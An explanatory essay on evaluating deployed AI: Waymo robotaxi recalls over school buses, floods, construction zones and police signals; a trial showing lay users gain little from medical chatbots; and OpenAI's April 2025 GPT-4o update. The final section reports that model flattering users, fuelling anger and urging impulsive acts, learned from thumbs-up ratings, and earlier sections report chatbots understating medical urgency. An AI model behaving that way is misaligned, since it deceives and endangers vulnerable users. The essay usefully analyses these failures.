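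On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified dated from after the update. The update may still have helped, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix lasted almost a year, so the number of incidents per week could have fallen sharply. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. But the company had declared the problem solved in 2025, and on the evidence so far it had foreseen this situation and wrongly thought it fixed.

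### A power cut and a flooded road

In December 2025 a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics.

Stopping is usually safe for a single car that can't work out what to do, but much less safe when dozens of cars do it at once and fire engines need the road. Dead traffic lights are common enough that learner drivers are expected to know the rule for them, so Waymo almost certainly foresaw a car meeting them at a single junction. The cars handled them badly across a city, where much of the local fleet had the same difficulty because of one event.

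In a different kind of failure, an empty Waymo car drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. Its software had detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and recalled 3,791 cars, with software dating back to March 2022. Hodge and colleagues reviewed ways to detect unusual inputs, but in this case Waymo had foreseen floods and its software detected the water, then responded wrongly.

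The same day, Waymo used weather rules and changes to the cars' maps to bar them from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and began work on a permanent fix. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits had probably been too narrow.

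### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into work zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

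Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in a robotaxi that entered a work zone that month. He saw construction signs and police lights ahead, and the car sped up. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes his interview with a local station, in which he said he thought they were going to die. Slade recognised the danger without any training in the system, but he was not making the driving decisions.

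Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might cross a line of cones to move away from merging traffic. This second cause resembles the school bus fault, where a rule against obstructing a bus overrode the rule to stop for it. Better recognition of cones or buses would not help when the software prioritises the wrong danger.

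The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow a car that might be inside one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to help more often. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, perhaps because passenger service resumed later.

The remedy did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures. Waymo had foreseen closed lanes but handled them badly in April, and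 by November it wrongly thought it had fixed the problem.

These failures are rare per trip. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes Waymo's figure of over half a million trips a week. At that rate, Waymo made roughly 2.6 million trips between 1 October and 6 November, or one closed-lane incident per 330,000 trips. A person driving twice a day would take about 450 years to make 330,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips don't use a freeway.

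The incidents also came in groups, with five cars in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three near Burlingame on 5 November. Human drivers' mistakes at a set of cones are largely independent, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead others. The number of confusing sites may therefore matter more than the number of trips. Shared software also means that one good update can correct the whole fleet.

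### California's ban

On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls this a "traffic break" and explains that officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes, usually so that somebody can clear debris or an accident ahead. There are no signs with instructions for drivers. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, as he thinks any other driver would.

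This case comes closest to an unforeseen situation. Waymo may have foreseen police on a freeway but not that they would use their own cars as a moving barrier, though the practice is routine in California and Waymo had driven there for years. The June update had improved the robotaxis' response to emergency vehicles, but only when the software detected that a robotaxi might be in a construction zone.

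The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the work zones near Burlingame and the traffic break. Rules from April 2026 allow the DMV to restrict part of a company's operation, so Waymo could continue on other streets. The company stopped freeway rides in its other markets on the same day but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

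The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. At the end of November 2026, the ban was still in force, freeway rides were suspended nationwide and Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane defect.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,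 manual traffic control* gives a shorter, consistent account.

The car recognised the officer and obeyed his signal to stop, but wrongly stopped obeying it once he was out of view. A signal to stop applies until the officer gives another one, so the right action depends on what the car saw several seconds earlier as well as what it sees now. The software may have lost track of the officer, or kept track of him but dropped the instruction, and either fault would produce the same movement.

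A simple calculation shows what the car should have assumed. Suppose an officer changes his signal every 30 seconds on average, with no regular rhythm, and a lorry hides him for three seconds. The chance that he has changed the signal in that time is

1 − e^(−3/30) ≈ 10%

so the order to stop is still in force with a probability of about 90%. Waiting for the lorry to pass costs a few seconds. Driving on means disobeying the officer nine times in ten, at a junction where he may be holding traffic back because of something that the car can't see. On 8 May there was indeed a second vehicle out of view.

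Which kind of distribution shift this was depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the current view, a clear junction with no visible officer normally means "go" but here meant "stop". This looks like concept shift, because the same input called for a different answer. If the input includes the previous ten seconds, it contains the officer's signal, and the right answer for it never changed. The input was just rare, which makes this covariate shift. By giving the software a longer memory, a developer can therefore turn a problem that no amount of data would solve into one that more data could solve.

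Tests could easily miss the fault. A car would pass any test in which the officer stayed in view. If the testers looked only for collisions, it would also pass when he disappeared from view but nothing came round the corner. Suppose an officer is directing traffic at one junction in 100,000, other vehicles hide him in one in 20 of those cases, and a car emerges at that moment in one in 50 of the cases where he is hidden. The combination then occurs once in 100 million junctions. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week, with 20 junctions per trip, would meet it about every ten weeks.

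Waymo had anticipated hand signals but handled this one badly. It began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November.

### Restricting use as a remedy

Waymo restricted its cars' use of flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, while the hand-signal update took months. A company can restrict use before its engineers know why the software failed. The University of Michigan's hospital did something similar when it switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. A restriction also leaves the software unchanged on the roads that remain open, so it can't introduce a new fault there the way the August 2025 release did.

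The method works only if the company can tell in advance where the dangerous situation will occur. Waymo can avoid freeways because it knows where they are. It can map roadworks that the authorities announce in advance, but not an accident that suddenly closes a lane. Weather rules depend on forecasts, and water can collect on a street that nobody had marked as likely to flood. Police officers may direct traffic at any junction, so no practical restriction would have prevented the collision of 8 May.

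Keeping robotaxis off freeways makes some trips longer, and a company that earns money from trips has a reason to lift the restriction early. Waymo lifted its freeway restrictions twice in 2026 after changes that it considered adequate, and both times its cars entered closed lanes again. Under the DMV's ban, by contrast, someone outside the company decides when the evidence is good enough.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

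Waymo bases its safety case on crash rates. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 80% fewer with any injury and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The method is to divide the number of crashes by "rider-only" miles, those driven without a human at the wheel, and compare the result with an estimated rate for human drivers. One of the studies behind this approach, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.14 million such miles. A rate is necessary because raw counts mostly reflect the size of the fleet. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found a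 falling crash rate per million miles (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The analysis is useful support from outside the company, though it compares Waymo with its own past and not with human drivers.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine what such comparisons can establish. They regard a study that includes a mileage figure as much stronger evidence than a count of crash reports, which may be incomplete, unverified or duplicated. But the study's result still depends on whether the human drivers used similar roads, in similar places and conditions. Waymo has the most complete data on its cars, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication, though they do not conclude that the company's studies are wrong.

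Waymo's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive, makes it harder to compare their safety fairly with that of human drivers. When Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, it removes some dangerous miles from its record, but people may still drive there and crash. Researchers can correct for this only by excluding the same roads in the same weather from the human crash rate. Most of Waymo's experience also predates its freeway service, so its overall record is weak evidence about its safety on freeways.

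A more basic limitation is that crash rates omit dangerous errors that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault in its 2025 recall or from the November closed-lane incidents, so neither raised its crash rate. If a car drives past a school bus's stop arm and no child happens to be crossing, the crash rate is the same as if the car had stopped.

An average for human drivers may also be the wrong standard for a particular situation. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, partly into whether the car was cautious enough outside a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have gone even slower, regardless of how fast the average driver goes there.

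### Safer on average, worse in rare situations

A fleet's average crash rate depends on how often it drives in each kind of situation, just as a chatbot's failure rate depends on how often it gets each kind of request. Let w be the share of miles driven in some rare situation. Suppose robotaxis crash a fifth as often as humans in ordinary driving but ten times as often in the rare situation. The rates below, in crashes per million miles, are invented.

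| | Ordinary driving | Rare situation | Average if w is 0.01% | Average if w is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Robotaxis | 0.2 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When the rare situation makes up one mile in 10,000, robotaxis have 80% fewer crashes overall than human drivers, and the weakness barely affects the average. If the company expands into places where the situation makes up one mile in 100, its crash rate doubles although the software is the same. Widening the operational design domain in this way causes covariate shift. The robotaxis still have 61% fewer crashes than human drivers, and they become worse than human drivers only when the rare situation exceeds about 4% of miles.

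The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. In this example, robotaxis make ordinary traffic much safer for passengers and other drivers, but they make road work more dangerous, and road workers face the rare situation far more often than anyone else. A city could accept that tradeoff because of the lives saved, but road workers would have good reason to ask for a separate figure for their own risk.

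### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet takes years to produce good evidence about them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated the necessary distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, applied to miles instead of test queries, an automated fleet can show with 95% confidence that it is no worse only after driving this far without a death:

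3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. The 7.14 million miles in the study by Kusano and colleagues are too few to show much about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only 0.08 deaths over that distance. Injuries are much more common, so Waymo can make claims about them sooner.

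The 275 million miles are enough only if no deaths occur. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, but its fleet grew in that time, so the real total is probably higher. It has therefore come close to Kalra and Paddock's first threshold. But their calculation assumes a constant death rate, and Waymo's total combines miles driven on city streets and freeways by many versions of the software.

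Each software update makes past miles weaker evidence of present safety. On the strictest view, the count restarts at zero, because the updated car is a different driver. The software in the school bus recall was in wide use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 3 / 16 million, or about 19 per 100 million miles. That is 17 times the human rate, so this method could not show that a version used so briefly is as safe as human drivers.

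The strictest view throws away too much. An update that changes how a car treats school buses probably leaves its behaviour on an empty street as it was. One could give old miles a partial weight λ between 0 and 1:

useful miles = new miles + λ · old miles

It is hard to choose λ, the weight given to miles driven before a software update. Before August 2025, an engineer would have had good reason to set it close to 1 for school buses, since the update changed only how the software predicted other road users' movements. The correct value for school buses turned out to be near zero. If Waymo's software has improved steadily, its present crash rate is lower than its historical average, so old miles can also overstate the current risk.

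Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026 with that month's update. The incidents listed in the November recall start no earlier than October, so the updated cars may have driven on freeways for three months without a similar failure. That would not prove much about the update, because the remedy may have partly worked, or the cars may have met fewer confusing closures or made fewer freeway trips while the service was restarting.

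A staged release limits the harm from a bad update but is unlikely to reveal a rare fault early. Suppose Waymo installs a new version in 5% of its fleet for a week, which gives about 25,000 trips. If a fault occurs independently once in 330,000 trips, the chance that it appears at least once that week is about 7%. The chance is lower still if the fault occurs only at an unusual road closure and there is none where those cars are driving. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, Waymo would need about a million trips, which would take the entire fleet two weeks.

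## A trial of medical chatbots with members of the public

A robotaxi passenger gives the system little more than a destination, but someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to choose which symptoms to mention and then decide what to do with the reply. The user can get either choice wrong even if the model has extensive medical knowledge. ChatGPT was handling more than 40 million health questions a day by February 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

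Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared the information large language models (LLMs) can give about common illnesses with what people learn by using them. Their randomised trial involved 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They preregistered it, recording the design and analysis plan before collecting data.

### How the trial worked

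Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the symptoms in everyday words and included details of the patient's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Any condition on any of their lists counted as relevant.

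The researchers recruited participants online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming every condition that seemed relevant. The list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. Each group produced 600 responses.

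The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times. They added this part after preregistration, so their original plan covered the comparison with the control group but not the one between the models and their users.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
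| Control group | over 40% | no significant difference from participants using a model |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

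In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off without chatbots. The results support this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek help. With 600 responses per group and about 44% correct, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

The models were also poor judges of urgency without users involved, scoring 56.3% on their own. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, gave a likely reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026): models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from the kind of decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

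### Where the information was lost

To find out where things went wrong, the researchers searched every conversation for relevant conditions that the model had mentioned.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation with users, though the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance. Its users also reported the fewest relevant conditions on average. A developer who chose a model by its score on complete scenarios would have picked Llama 3, but the trial gave no evidence that Llama 3's users were better off.

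On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. This was partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and 16 of the opening messages lacked necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

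The models also made mistakes. Two conversations went wrong when the model gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a trip to Saudi Arabia. In two others, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. One reply recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

Some of the 26 points may come from a difference in what the models were asked. The researchers asked them directly to name the relevant conditions, while several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model might have had enough information to name the illness but answered only the question about stress.

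The larger loss came after the model replied. Models mentioned relevant conditions in 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one. Models typically suggested two or three conditions, and only 34% of their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions participants reported, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

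The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates this loss. An answer needed only one matching condition to count as correct, so a participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, while one who tried to pick the most likely condition could be marked wrong. But patients need to judge which explanation is plausible, and the participants had little basis for doing so.

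A simple calculation shows how much each loss matters. Let s be the share of conversations in which the model names a relevant condition, and k the share of those in which the participant then reports it. Leaving aside participants who thought of a relevant condition themselves,

share of correct answers = s · k

The chatbots made a relevant suggestion in 69% of conversations, but only 34.5% of users' answers were correct, so users kept a relevant suggestion about half the time they received one. A better chatbot might draw out every important symptom and make a relevant suggestion 95% of the time, as the models do alone. If users still kept only half of those suggestions, about 48% of answers would be correct, which is not far above the control group. If users instead recognised and kept every relevant suggestion, 69% of answers would be correct without any improvement in the questions.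 Perfecting the questions would therefore help less than getting users to pick out every relevant suggestion from a mixed list.

Ordinary tests of a model don't measure this second loss. If the model correctly suggests meningitis but the user decides it must be a migraine, the model's answer still counts as a success.

### Two messages about the same headache

Two participants using GPT-4o received the same scenario, in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The correct explanation is a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The Star printed both exchanges.

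The first participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested that this was a migraine or a tension headache. It recommended a dark room, fluids and an ordinary painkiller, and a visit to a doctor if the symptoms continued or got worse. Following this advice could be fatal for a person with a bleed around the brain.

The second participant also mentioned the stiff neck and the light, but wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

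In a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, Andrew Bean, who led the trial, said, "Very, very small words make very big differences." The difference between the replies is partly reasonable, because the first participant had left out the sudden start, an important sign of a bleed. But the first reply was dangerous even on the information given, since a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, but GPT-4o gave its advice without asking any questions.

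Two exchanges are not enough to tell which word mattered. The second message also described trouble concentrating and asked directly for advice, and either might have influenced the reply. The difference may also have been partly due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. The first message might produce the dangerous advice 90% of the time, or 20%. A researcher would have to send it many times to measure that rate, and then change one detail at a time to find out which one matters.

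### Exam questions and simulated patients

Medical exam questions are the usual way to test a model's medical knowledge before release. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But their scores on the questions about a condition were almost unrelated to how well participants did with that condition. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

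Noise may partly explain the lack of a relation between exam scores and results with users. MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a single answer could change a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. But noise does not explain why the exam scores were so much higher. Exam questions include all the relevant facts and list the correct answer among a few options, while people's messages often leave out relevant facts. This difference in inputs is a case of covariate shift.

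Simulated patients are a newer substitute for real users. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use simple language and consult another model. They ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants.

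A simulation that was always too optimistic by the same amount could still be useful, because a developer could correct for it. The researchers therefore checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. For the course of action, the slope relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. At a slope of 0.33, people did only about 10 points better where simulated patients did 30 points better. For naming conditions, the slope was close to zero or negative for all three models. These slopes are imprecise, with only ten scenarios per model, but they rule out a close match for naming conditions.

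The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Real participants given the same scenario disagreed with each other. The simulated patients probably agreed so often because they were all the same model with the same instructions, and nothing in those instructions told them to forget a symptom or misread a reply. A simulation with more varied patients might do better, and replayed messages from real users would at least contain real omissions. Researchers would still have to check either method against a trial with people.

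### Role-play, older models and web search

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act out scenarios, so they had little at stake. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, pointed out in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A sick person can answer follow-up questions that a scenario doesn't cover, and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully. But doctors had written out the participants' symptoms for them, whereas a sick person has to notice the symptoms first and may be frightened or confused. It is hard to know whether, overall, these differences would make sick people do better or worse than the participants.

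The control group could search the web, so the trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources of help rather than with no help. A chatbot might do more good in a country without a free and reliable site like the NHS's. The comparison has also become harder to repeat, because search engines rarely showed AI summaries when the trial took place and a new control group would probably see many more.

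The age of the models is a more serious objection. According to the article in The Star, OpenAI said that it had retired the version in the trial and that its newer models were much better at health questions. It also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That is an improvement, but it could mean a rise from 1% of conversations to 6% or from 10% to 60%. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. In 2024 the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so better medical knowledge could have raised that figure by at most five percentage points. Their judgement of urgency had much more room to improve.

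### Newer models, trained users and redesigned chatbots

OpenAI launched a health service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost 12 times as high if the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

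This test used written cases and no lay users, so it cannot show whether people now get more out of the model's knowledge. It suggests that poor judgement of urgency persisted after the 2024 models, but even that conclusion depends partly on the method. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that how questions are posed affects how many failures a test finds.

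Medical knowledge appears to help users a great deal, at least in some settings. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of the others got the diagnosis right.

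These students knew which findings mattered and could tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one, so they may have avoided both losses in the British trial. But medical training does not guarantee such a result. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

A short lesson on what to tell a chatbot (when the pain began, where it is, how bad it is) would be more practical than medical training for every user, but most people will never take one. Bean argues that the burden should not fall on users and that the chatbot should ask for these details, as a doctor does. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history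 matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

Google has built a chatbot on this principle. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes "Wayfinding AI", a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to ask for missing details. Its questions appear in the main column of the screen and its best answer so far in a separate column. In the main experiment, 130 American adults discussed a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which was which. They found Wayfinding AI more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

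Goh's objection about role-play does not apply to this experiment, since the participants asked about their own health. But the experiment measured their opinions, not whether they reached the right conclusion, and people can be very satisfied with a conversation that leaves them with the wrong idea. By the calculation above, better questions alone would leave the larger loss in place, unless showing the answer separately helps people understand it.

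Two large experiments come closer to repeating the trial. Syfrah (2025), an entry in a clinical trial registry, describes one with 6,360 adults in China who used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine to assess one of 48 written cases. Participants answered before and after using their tool, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved. The researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes, but excluded search engine users only if they finished in under three, which could favour the chatbot by removing more of its hasty users. The trial ended in July 2025, and its registry entry from that November gives no results.

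*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes the other experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned which patients got access to a medical chatbot in June and July 2025. They then used medical records to study prescriptions and later visits, up to December. These are real consequences for people who were seeking care. But a prescription depends on the doctor as well as the patient, so researchers can't tell directly from the records whether the patient understood what the chatbot said.

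None of this shows that the gap between a model and its lay users has narrowed since 2024. The most encouraging accuracy figures come from medical students, and the only evidence for the most encouraging redesign is about satisfaction.

### The cost of testing people and chatbots together

A safety test for a medical chatbot should measure the decision a person makes after using it. This requires participants, a correct answer for each case and a comparison group. Recording what each participant knew, what they told the chatbot and what it replied also helps the developer find out whether the chatbot needs to ask better questions or give better answers.

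A trial like this is slower and more expensive than a benchmark. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost only about £2,900, but the researchers also needed seven doctors, ethical approval and time to analyse the conversations. A developer can rerun 236 exam questions on every new version without recruiting anyone.

A much smaller trial would have been enough to reveal the main problem. Suppose 25 people had each worked through two scenarios, for £56 in total fees. At a 34.5% success rate, they would get about 17 of the 50 answers right, and usually between 10 and 24. The models alone would get about 47 right, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Comparing two good chatbots is harder. To reduce the margin of error from six percentage points to two, a developer would need about 4,700 responses per group, at roughly £5,300 in fees per group.

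Trials with people are also poorly suited to finding rare failures. If a certain dangerous reply never appears in 600 conversations, the rule of three shows only that its rate is probably below 0.5%. Automated tests can send far more queries, so developers need both. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google, proposes such a combination. It treats benchmarks as a cheap starting point that cannot establish how a system performs in real use, and recommends tests with users before a wide release and monitoring afterwards. However, its three main methods (exam-style questions, automatic grading by another model and expert review) all grade the model's output. The paper leaves the question of how users interpret that output mainly to the tests shortly before release, when a major redesign is most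 expensive.

Speed matters too, because models change often. The British researchers collected their data in less than eight weeks but published almost 16 months later, after OpenAI had retired the version they tested. A company that runs its own trial can act on the results at once. It would also need participants who resemble its users. The British participants all spoke English, but many chatbot users write in other languages. Somebody in pain who is writing in a second language may leave out even more.

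## ChatGPT's flattering update of 2025 and its users in distress

Unlike the participants in the British trial, ChatGPT's users can influence the models they use, because OpenAI trains new versions partly on the ratings people give to replies. Training on these ratings probably contributed to an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That October, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot that agrees too readily may be dangerous for them.

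### How the update learned to flatter

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them.

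OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

To make an update, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on good replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In its simplest form, such a score is a weighted sum:

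R = w_1 · r_1 + … + w_n · r_n

where each r is a reward signal and each w is its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Adding a new reward signal can change which reply scores highest, even if every other signal stays the same. In an invented example, a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores two points higher than a flattering one on the main reward signal, but three points lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank reply leads by one point. With equal weights, the flattering reply leads by half a point. The order reverses once the ratings have more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

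Besides the thumbs-up signal, the update included work on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account, published days later, says that several changes may have contributed but does not separate their effects, so it is unclear whether the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

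Ratings are an imperfect guide to what is good for people. A user rates a reply when he reads it, and he doesn't go back to change the rating if he loses his savings a year later. A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up because it usually means something went wrong. Ratings can also cause feedback shift. If people who dislike flattery start using ChatGPT less, more of the ratings will come from people who enjoy it, and the next version will learn from those ratings.

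### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI checked the update with offline evaluations (automated tests without real users), safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts and an A/B test. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond.

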